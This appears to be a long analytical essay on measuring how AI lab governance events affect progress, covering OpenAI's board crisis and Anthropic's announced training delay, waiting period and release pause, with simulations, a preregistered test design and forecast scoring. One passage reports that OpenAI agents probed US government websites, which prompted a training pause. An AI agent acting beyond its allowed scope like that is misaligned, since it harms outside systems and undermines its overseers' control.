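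Hiring may provide an earlier sign. *Is OpenAI OK?* predicts that people interested in safety will avoid a company that has pushed such people out. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, which fits that prediction. But the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1, even though DeepMind had not broken up a safety team in the same way. Anthropic was also growing quickly and attracting people from all its rivals. A better test would compare safety researchers with other engineers at the same lab, before and after the departures.

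## Deliberate delays as a cleaner test

Outsiders have to guess how much work a lab has lost when researchers resign, but a lab that slows itself down on purpose can announce in advance what it is holding back and for how long. Anthropic made such an announcement on 30 November 2026, so analysts can plan how to study this governance shock before its effects appear.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the changes in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down.

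Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. It also wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will wait longer if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

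The company is also moving staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that uses rewards) and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following them.

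Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. Constantin reports that some launches slipped as a result. Press coverage made this pause easy to confuse with the training delay. Nolan's headline is about a pause in the release of the next model, but the article is mainly about training. Eadicicco (2026) leads with the release pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. An analyst who coded the event from headlines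 could record the two measures as one.

The last column of the table gives rough judgements.

| Measure | Announced size | What it should slow | When public scores could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | At least six weeks | The next generation of models | When the first of them comes out |
| Staff moves | Dozens, then more than 100 | Research on capability | Over one to three years |
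| Waiting period | 14 days for each frontier model | Research that uses AI | Gradually |
| Release pause | Until classifiers improve | Releases, but not research | At once |

### Why a chosen delay is easier to study

The main advantage of a deliberate delay is that the analyst knows roughly how large the disturbance was. Anthropic has announced a delay of at least 42 days to a particular stage of training, whereas nobody can say how many days of work OpenAI lost when Mira Murati resigned. The analyst also knows which model to watch and how it should be affected, because if pretraining starts later and nothing else changes, the finished model should arrive later.

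The staff who changed teams still work for Anthropic, so their moves do not directly strengthen a rival the way resignations can. Because the new model does not exist yet, an analyst can also choose which outcome to measure and which labs to compare before seeing any results, which nobody could do for OpenAI's board crisis.

Even so, the dates are inexact. The essay says only that Anthropic "recently decided" on the delay, so insiders knew before 30 November, but outsiders do not know how long before. It also gives months rather than days. A delay of "at least six weeks, from November to January" could be six weeks (20 November to 1 January) or thirteen (1 November to 31 January).

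### Why it is still not an experiment

In an experiment, a researcher would decide at random which labs had to wait. Anthropic chose to wait, and it chose when.

Anthropic may have picked a moment when waiting would barely slow its work. A reader called Archimedes raised this possibility in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post that quotes the essay's paragraph on the delay. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case pretraining would have started in January without any new policy, and the delay had no effect. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham. That may be right, but we cannot tell from benchmark scores whether the delay was a sham.

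Anthropic's position in the race may also have influenced the choice. A third reader, RogerDearnaley, argued that the company was less worried about Chinese rivals than before, and that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. A lab that delays when it is ahead may lose some of its lead through regression to the mean, even if the delay itself has no effect. This could apply to Anthropic, because Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record well above the earlier trend.

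New funding could offset the effect of a delay on AI progress. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If it spends much of that on chips, its models could improve quickly in 2027 despite the delay, and an analyst might conclude that the delay had not slowed them.

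We can't tell from Anthropic's share price whether investors welcomed the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, ABC News reports, but rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to break encryption with AI. Nolan notes that Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts doubted them. The shares had also traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate their normal movement.

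OpenAI's pauses are harder to use. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company halted training of its latest models on 25 September 2026, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It did not say how long the pause would last, so nobody can predict how large the effect should be. At 14 ECI points a year, each week of lost progress would amount to about 0.27 points.

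An earlier pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Condon dates it to July, but Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training. If both describe the same pause, either it lasted for weeks or the press learned of it late. OpenAI's problems with its agents could also explain any later slowdown, since fixing them takes time even if training continues.

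OpenAI also released a new model four days after the September pause began, according to *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (Le Recul, 2026), an article from a small French news site. That model was presumably trained before the pause, so a study of released models could have recorded progress at OpenAI in the same week that it stopped training.

### Simulating the missing comparison

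Forecasters have tried to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures by simulating AI progress with and without them. In a simulation, the analyst can observe the counterfactual:

delay = *T*(with the measure) − *T*(without it)

where *T* is the date on which the simulated AI reaches some level of ability. The analyst repeats this for many plausible settings of the model and reports a typical difference.

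The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains a model of how AI progress could speed up as AI takes over more AI research. The group's own estimates appear in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

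| Measure | Level of ability | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
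| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The six-week pretraining delay sets progress back by only two or three days, while the simulated two-week wait sets it back by over a month, mainly because the pretraining delay happens once and the wait applies again and again. Lifland also points out that Anthropic's researchers can keep improving existing models and finding better training methods while pretraining is on hold, and the January run can use whatever they find. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives this build-up of unused methods as a reason to restrict the use of new models rather than their training. Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate for the pretraining delay.

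The rows also measure delays to different levels of ability. A wait slows each step of research a little, and the lost time adds up, so superintelligence is delayed longer than automated research.

Repeated waits would still delay research by less than their combined length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day pledge inadequate and assumes, for the sake of argument, six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. If research stopped completely during each wait, six waits would delay it by 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of 37 days because Anthropic's staff would continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

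A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose better AI doubles the speed of a lab's research every *D* days. A lab whose AI is always *L* days out of date then works at this share of its usual speed:

relative speed = 2^(−*L*/*D*)

| Research speed doubles every | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 97% | 89% |
| 180 days | 95% | 79% |
| 60 days | 85% | 50% |

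If the pace of research doubled every year, roughly the change METR estimated at Anthropic, a 14-day wait would reduce progress in the first year by about ten days, and a 60-day wait by about 39. If research sped up much faster than that, the same waits would reduce progress by far more. The calculation doesn't account for slower research also postponing the next gain in speed.

The simulated waits are stricter than Anthropic's pledge. Lifland's estimates for a 60-to-90-day wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only a model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company could make many small improvements and argue that none qualifies. Anthropic also calls its wait an experiment, whereas Lifland's 14-day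 estimates assume the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress.

A simulation is good for comparing policies because everything else stays equal. In Gould and Bostock's results, for example, the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 times its own length and the 60-day wait by 2.1 times, so the longer wait adds less delay per day. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" that he hoped for in his September essay.

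But a simulation cannot be used to check its own assumptions. Whoever runs this one must first assume either that Anthropic's chips stood idle in December or that they went to other training, so the results are not evidence of which happened. Lifland also warns that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The two sets of estimates look consistent, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so an error in it would affect both.

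### What public scores could reveal

If the later start set Anthropic back by a full six weeks, the loss at the recent pace of the frontier would be

14 × 42/365 = 1.6 ECI points

Epoch's lower bound for a new frontier model at the start of 2027 is 3.7 points below its trend, more than twice the loss from a six-week delay. Even if progress were twice as fast, that loss would be only 3.2 points.

If scores vary around the trend in a bell curve, a model on schedule has a 5% chance of falling below the lower bound, and one six weeks behind has about an 18% chance. A delay of two or three days, as in Lifland's simulation, raises the chance only to about 5.5%, a difference too small to detect with any realistic number of releases.

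Anthropic's other measures, particularly the loss of senior staff from the teams that build its models, could increase the total effect. A public test is therefore worth preparing, but mainly to detect a large slowdown.

### A test to register for 2027

An analyst registers a test in advance by publishing the full, dated method before the results exist. This prevents the analyst from trying several methods and reporting the most striking result. The design below is illustrative.

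| Element | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Did Anthropic's released models improve more slowly after the measures of 30 November 2026 than they would have otherwise? |
| Outcome | Anthropic's average running best on the ECI from 1 July to 31 December 2027, minus its running best on 30 November 2026 |
| Models that count | Those that any paying customer can use, from the first day of access |
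| Comparison labs | Google, Meta and OpenAI, with equal weight, then Google and Meta alone |
| Forecast | A prediction of the same outcome, with a 90% interval, from Anthropic's scores up to 30 November 2026 |
| Data | The first ECI table that Epoch publishes after 15 January 2028, for every score in the final comparison |
| Result that counts as a slowdown | Anthropic's gain is below the forecast's lower bound and at least four points below the average gain of the comparison labs, with and without OpenAI |

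The window starts in July because pretraining will begin in January at the earliest, and the model then needs further training and safety tests. If the first model from the delayed run comes out later than expected, the analyst should extend the window by the amount set in the registration. Averaging over six months reduces the influence of any single release.

Anthropic has to both fall short of its forecast and lose ground to rivals, because either could happen for other reasons. If chips became scarce in 2027, every lab might fall short of its forecast, but Anthropic would not necessarily lose ground. Rivals could also gain on Anthropic simply because they started further back, even if its own gain matched the forecast. OpenAI's pauses could hide a slowdown at Anthropic, so the analyst runs the comparison both with and without OpenAI.

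Four points is about three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Before registering, the analyst should calculate the same difference for other labs and earlier dates. If gaps of four points are common, the threshold needs to be higher. With so few comparison labs, the analyst should not promise statistical significance in the registration.

It should also state what happens if the comparison labs change course. Amodei is asking Congress to slow the whole industry, and a law that took effect in mid-2027 would slow the rivals too. A sensible rule would end the window on the day such a law takes effect. If one rival adopts a long pause of its own, the analyst can report the result with and without that rival.

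Anthropic's scores in the first half of 2027 need a separate analysis, because the release pause could keep them flat even if research is going well. If the scores jump to the forecast level when releases resume, the pause probably affected only the release dates. If the new models still score below the forecast, it becomes more likely that research slowed.

A six-week setback would probably not meet the conditions for a slowdown. Researchers should therefore state in the registration that a negative result is evidence against a very large setback, but not evidence that the delay caused no setback.

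### Records that would make the test decisive

Anthropic's internal records could settle much of what public scores leave open.

| Record | Use in the test |
|---|---|
| The planned start of pretraining before the decision, and the actual start | To confirm that there was a delay and measure it |
| Computing use for each project, week by week | To see whether the chips stood idle or did other work |
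| Dated scores of unreleased models | To separate slower research from later release |
| The date each model finished training and the date staff first used it for capabilities research | To check the 14-day wait |
| The names, teams and dates of staff moves, including replacements | To measure how much research capacity moved |
| Forecasts of the next model's ability from before the decision | To estimate what would have happened without the delay |

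The planned start date would answer Archimedes's question directly. There was a real delay if a document from October scheduled pretraining for mid-November, but not if it scheduled pretraining for January. Computing records matter almost as much, because the lab may have recovered part of the lost time by moving chips to other training.

Some of these records probably exist already. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output of the same employees over time and compared the hours worked by people and AI agents. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A count of the people who changed teams could therefore be a poor measure of how much work moved with them, so the test would also need agents' hours.

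Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They could check these records without publishing them, though readers would then have to trust their conclusions, as with much of METR's assessment.

Two proposals for stricter waiting periods would also produce better evidence. annawang proposes that a company send an auditor a hash of each model (a short code calculated from its exact weights), then wait a fixed number of days before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The auditor would then have a dated record that the company could not alter. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Outsiders could then score every model before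 it contributed to the next one.

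## What commentators predicted and what followed

An analyst can record a prediction about Anthropic's delay before any results exist. Commentators did the same for OpenAI's earlier shocks in newsletters, interviews and social media posts, but seldom in a form that anyone could check. Comparing their predictions with later events shows how well they understood the shocks at the time, but not what the shocks caused, because a prediction can come true for reasons the forecaster never considered.

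### Rules for a fair comparison

Anyone comparing forecasts with outcomes should decide in advance which forecasts to count. A reasonable rule would count a forecast if it appeared within three months of the shock, has a deadline, and can be checked by outsiders.

The three-month limit matters because later forecasters have already seen part of the outcome. Expectations that people mention only in hindsight don't count either. In an investment newsletter published by Mauldin Economics on Monday 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Stephen McBride recalled expecting Microsoft's shares to fall by about 10% that morning. McBride had already dropped that forecast after learning that Microsoft was hiring Altman. The shares rose by 2%, but this doesn't count as a failed forecast because McBride mentioned it only after dropping it.

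The deadline matters because a forecast that a company will decline "eventually" can never fail.

The search can also favour forecasts that failed spectacularly, just as a list of shocks built from press coverage favours those followed by a slowdown. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the outlets and search terms beforehand and keeping every forecast found. Prediction platforms such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket are a good place to start, because their questions come with deadlines and probabilities. The analyst should decide in advance what time to record each probability. OpenAI changed its chief executive three times in five days, so probabilities recorded a few hours apart could differ widely.

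### Scoring probabilities

The usual measure for a forecast with a probability is the Brier score:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in November 2023 one forecaster gave an 80% chance that OpenAI would lose half its staff within a year, and another gave 10%. OpenAI did not, so the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.01. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

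Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 100% gives a worse score of 0.30.

It takes many questions to tell skill from luck, though. On ten unrelated questions, a forecaster who correctly says 70% will beat one who always says 50% by 0.04 on average, but luck typically moves the ten-question average by about 0.06. The advantage would be twice the typical effect of luck only after about 84 questions. One governance shock can't provide that many unrelated questions. Altman's return, for example, affected OpenAI's staff, its valuation and its relationship with Microsoft all at once.

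Most commentators don't give probabilities, so it is safer to mark their forecasts right, wrong or too vague to score. If an analyst converted "will" into a probability, the score would depend on the number chosen. A failed forecast scores 0.81 if "will" is read as 90% and 0.49 if it is read as 70%.

Words like "could" and "might" usually make a forecast too vague to test. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, then adds, "We also might not." This expresses uncertainty honestly, but no outcome could prove it wrong.

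Conditional forecasts need separate treatment because they can't be tested unless their condition is met. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. He did return, so nobody knows how many would have left.

### Thirteen forecasts

The table gives thirteen forecasts about OpenAI and its rivals. Seven come from McBride's newsletter and two from Gwern's essay on OpenAI's possible decline. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) quoted Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group. After Murati resigned that September, Hetzner quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus and reported Musk's schedule for xAI's next model, Grok 3. The table includes forecasts without deadlines because leaving them out would hide how common they are.

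| Shock | Forecast | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | McBride: OpenAI will lose 50% of its employees within a year | About 18% of staff left a year, judging by SignalFire's retention figures | Wrong |
| Nov 2023 | McBride: OpenAI will lose 90% of its valuation within a year | Ten months later it was seeking capital at $150 billion, up from about $80 billion | Wrong |
| Nov 2023 | McBride: Altman's team at Microsoft will build GPT-5 very fast | Altman returned to OpenAI, which released GPT-5 in August 2025 | Wrong |
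| Nov 2023 | McBride: AI development will speed up | The frontier's pace roughly doubled from September 2024 | Too vague: no deadline |
| Nov 2023 | McBride: OpenAI's demise will produce many new competitors | Competition grew, but OpenAI survived | Too vague: no number or deadline |
| Nov 2023 | McBride: all the top talent will leave OpenAI | Almost nobody left at once, but several research leaders left in 2024 | Too vague: no names or deadline |
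| Nov 2023 | McBride: Microsoft will restrict OpenAI's computing power | Altman never joined Microsoft, so the expected rivalry did not arise | Too vague: no amount or deadline |
| May 2024 | Newman: outsiders may start to ask whether OpenAI could "implode" | OpenAI set ten more ECI records by April 2026 | Too vague: a question |
| May 2024 | *Is OpenAI OK?*: OpenAI may slow down and forfeit its lead | Anthropic and Google each led for a time | Too vague: no deadline |
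| May 2024 | *Is OpenAI OK?*: or the departures may not matter much, and OpenAI will stay ahead | OpenAI led most of the time, but not always | Too vague: no deadline |
| Sept 2024 | Marcus: valuing OpenAI at $150 billion is "absolutely insane" | OpenAI's revenue grew quickly | Too vague: no price or date |
| Sept 2024 | Musk: xAI will release Grok 3 in December | Epoch dates Grok 3 to April 2025 | Wrong |
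| Sept 2024 | Hetzner: if it is on time, Grok 3 could overtake GPT-4o | It was late, but scored about ten points higher | Too vague: "could" |

Four of the forecasts were wrong, nine were too vague to judge, and none was clearly right. One newsletter supplied more than half of the forecasts, so these totals do not measure the accuracy of commentators in general.

McBride stated the first three forecasts in the newsletter without any condition, while nearly all of OpenAI's staff were demanding Altman's return. McBride might object that the forecasts assumed Altman would stay away and no longer applied once he came back, but anyone forecasting OpenAI's next year had to allow for his return. McBride was also selling tickets to an online event about AI shares the next evening, and so had a reason to make the news sound dramatic and good for investors.

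Marcus's remark was about OpenAI's value, so later benchmark scores cannot be used to judge whether he was right. Revenue is more relevant. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That makes a $150 billion valuation look less extravagant, but Marcus had not said what the company was worth or when investors would find out.

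GPT-4o was the wrong model to compare with Grok 3. Hetzner described it as OpenAI's most advanced model, but two weeks earlier OpenAI had released o1-preview, which scores about seven points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI. By the time Grok 3 reached 139.1 in April 2025, OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7.

Former employees mostly complained about OpenAI's behavior rather than predicting what would happen to its models. Goldman quotes Leike's charge that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Gretchen Krueger, a departing policy researcher, suggested that the company was sowing division among its safety and ethics teams. When Simo announced an exit in July 2026, Platformer described OpenAI's focus as "in flux" but made no checkable prediction. Any one-year forecasts about that exit cannot be checked until July 2027.

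### Who has held the record

Forecasts about OpenAI's lead are easier to check than forecasts about its culture. Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists 13 reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one.

The more expensive "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models inflate that count slightly. Without them, OpenAI has eight of the eleven records. Counting the days each lab spent in the lead avoids this problem, because the totals are the same with or without the Pro versions. The table gives an illustrative calculation from Epoch's scores. The last column compares OpenAI's best score with the best score from any rival on the final day of each period.

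| Period | OpenAI led | Anthropic led | Google led | OpenAI's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March to 17 November 2023 | 248 days | 0 | 0 | +5.1 points |
| To 17 November 2024 | 242 days | 124 days | 0 | +2.4 points |
| To 17 November 2025 | 349 days | 0 | 16 days | +3.4 points |
| To 1 September 2026 | 181 days | 84 days | 23 days | −0.8 points |

OpenAI led all the time before the crisis, 66% of the time in the following year, 96% in the year after that and 63% since, so its lead did not decline steadily. It first lost the lead on 29 February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. The loss of researchers cannot explain this, because hardly anyone had left OpenAI for good by then, 104 days after Altman's dismissal.

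The new leader was ahead by less than three points in eight of the nine changes of leader, and by less than one point in two of those eight. Claude Fable 5's lead in June 2026 was one of the two. ProPakistani reported a score of 161 against GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, which gave Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Epoch's later table puts the difference at 0.8 points, with error bands more than five points wide. Anthropic's 84 days in the lead include the 19 days when the US directive kept customers from using Fable 5.

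The choice of end date can also change the result. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, OpenAI went from leading by 3.4 points to trailing by 2.8.

The lead has changed several more times since Epoch compiled that table. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the ECI record with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it about a week later. Hong (2026) also puts these two models at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, an account of Epoch's test of AI on office work. Epoch changed its method between the 166 and the 174, so the difference is not a reliable measure of progress.

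Other tests give conflicting results on which lab is ahead. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the model five points behind Fable 5.1 on the firm's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another comparison by Artificial Analysis gives both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 a score of 53, presumably on a different version of the index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, but judged it poor at software engineering. Lee had found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra, which scored a record 170 on the mathematics part of the ECI but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the lead, and a buyer could reasonably prefer either depending on the work.

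### The case that OpenAI is in decline

*Is OpenAI OK?* offers the most developed forecast that OpenAI would lose its lead. The essay starts from Sutskever's exit in May 2024 and describes the board crisis as about nine months past, which suggests it was written in August 2024. But one passage mentions July 2025, so its author clearly revised it. An analyst should score the earliest saved version, since later edits may already reflect what happened.

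Gwern describes two possible futures. In one, many good researchers have left but OpenAI keeps advancing faster than everyone else. In the other, OpenAI has already lost what made it exceptional, but outsiders will not notice for years, while it keeps enlarging its models along a path others can see and reports ever larger revenue. Eventually progress requires a new idea, and OpenAI misses it. Gwern cites Baidu as an example, since its researchers published the first modern paper on how AI improves with scale. No Baidu model has held the ECI record.

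In this strong form, the thesis is consistent with most of the evidence that people would use against it. OpenAI's higher valuation counts against McBride's forecast but not against Gwern's, because Gwern expected the finances to look good during a decline. GPT-5's record in August 2025 does not refute the thesis either, because Gwern assumes that OpenAI had settled GPT-5's design before the crisis and asks whether the company had enough ideas left for a GPT-6.

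By the essay's criteria, GPT-6 Astra is therefore the first fair test. OpenAI did produce a GPT-6, and it was about as good as the best rival model. That is far from a collapse, but much weaker than OpenAI's position in 2023, when GPT-4 led by several points for months.

Reasoning models are a more serious difficulty for the thesis, because they were the most important new idea in AI after the crisis and OpenAI released them first. A defender could answer that the work began before the crisis. The essay mentions Q\*, a rumoured OpenAI project that press reports later linked to reasoning models, and notes that many of the people behind such research had left. But if every later success can be credited to work begun before the crisis, no success can count against the thesis until the ideas from that period run out, and outsiders do not know when that will be.

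The best reply to Gwern is that rivals would have caught up anyway, since they were already gaining quickly before the board acted. On 17 May 2023, six months before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's best ECI score was 11.5 points ahead of the nearest rival in Epoch's table. The lead was 5.1 points on the day of the dismissal and 1.6 points six months later, so OpenAI lost more of it in the six months before the crisis than in the six months after. The table omits Anthropic's first Claude model, released in March 2023, so the lead in May was probably somewhat smaller than 11.5 points.

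Labs with few obvious ties to OpenAI also gained on it. Between the dismissal and September 2026, Alibaba's gap to OpenAI's best score shrank from 13.6 points to 5.3, and Google's from 11.5 to 4.6. Gwern accepts part of this argument, writing that once OpenAI had shown that larger models work, it took little genius to follow. Catching up was not automatic, though, since Mistral fell from 14.4 points behind to 19.2 over the same period.

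On present evidence, the reply is stronger than Gwern's thesis. The part of the essay that has held up worst is his view that there were "not all that many worlds" between continued dominance and hidden decay. OpenAI has ended up in between, sharing the lead with other labs.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. A rival can draw level with OpenAI by copying it, but can't get far ahead that way. If rivals simply caught up, OpenAI and Anthropic should keep taking the record from each other, and two equally strong labs would each hold it about half the time. If OpenAI is in decline, it should hold the record less often and fall further behind. An analyst could test for decline by registering a prediction now that OpenAI will hold the ECI record for less than a fifth of 2027 and 2028 combined, and will be further behind at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2027. Tracing the origins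 of new training methods would also help distinguish the two explanations, as it would with the safety departures.

Even if OpenAI clearly declined, the board crisis may not have been the cause. Gwern began to wonder about OpenAI in 2021, when news broke of the departures that led to Anthropic. If those departures started the decline, it would have happened even if the board had not dismissed Altman.

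### Allowing for a general bias

A forecaster can misjudge a lab after a shock by misjudging AI progress as a whole. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, made the largest errors, along with the general public. AI researchers did better, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

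Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but it had reached 94% by September. He had also expected 23% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before then.

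*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that to about 75%. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd considers them correct.

Todd's review mostly covers forecasts from 2025, after OpenAI's first three shocks, so it is only indirect evidence of what people believed in 2023 and 2024. But the same mistake was easy to make then. Even with no opinion about OpenAI's board, someone who extended Epoch's non-reasoning trend from November 2023 would have expected the frontier to reach about 145 by September 2026, about 17 points below the 162.5 it actually reached.

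An analyst can separate the two kinds of error if a forecaster also says what will happen to rival labs:

error about the shock = (forecast for OpenAI − forecast for rivals) − (result for OpenAI − result for rivals)

The next table uses an invented forecast from November 2023 and the actual gains over the following year. The rivals are Anthropic, Google and Meta.

| Gain in ECI points over one year | Forecast | Result | Error |
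|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 10.45 | 6.45 too low |
| Rivals' average | 7 | 15.53 | 8.53 too low |
| OpenAI minus rivals | −3 | −5.08 | 2.08 too high |

Most of this forecaster's error in the first row, which looks like a large overestimate of the damage, came from expecting too little of AI in general. Relative to its rivals, OpenAI did even worse than forecast. This comparison makes the forecast look better, but it doesn't show that the crisis did any harm, since rivals catching up could explain nearly all of the difference.

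Few commentators mention rivals, so the correction is hard to apply to real forecasts, but it can help with Gwern's suggestion that OpenAI might slow down. From Altman's dismissal to September 2026, OpenAI's best score rose by 35.5 points, or 12.7 a year, compared with about 7 a year before GPT-4, so OpenAI did not slow down in the ordinary sense. It did lose ground to its main rivals, and that comparison is the fairer test of a forecast about one company when the whole field was speeding up.

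### When a forecast comes true for another reason

McBride's forecast that AI would speed up would count as right if it had come with a one-year deadline, since the frontier rose by about 10.5 points in the year after the newsletter, faster than before. But McBride expected the speedup to come from OpenAI collapsing and its researchers working faster at Microsoft and new companies, free of colleagues who worried about safety. OpenAI did not collapse, Altman was back within days, and most of the rise came when OpenAI released reasoning models.

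It is harder to judge an explanation when its premises are true. Senior researchers did leave OpenAI, as Gwern emphasised, and OpenAI did come to share its lead. How much this supports Gwern's explanation depends on how likely a shared lead was without any decline. Suppose it had a 90% chance if the departures had seriously weakened OpenAI, and a 75% chance if rivals were simply catching up. Seeing a shared lead then multiplies the odds of Gwern's explanation by

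0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2

A reader who began at 50% should move to about 55%. These probabilities are invented, but any plausible probability that rivals would catch up is high, since they were already closing the gap in 2023.

A more specific forecast could have provided much stronger evidence. If Gwern had named a method in 2024 and correctly predicted that OpenAI would overlook it and its former researchers would develop it elsewhere, catching up would be a poor explanation for the result.
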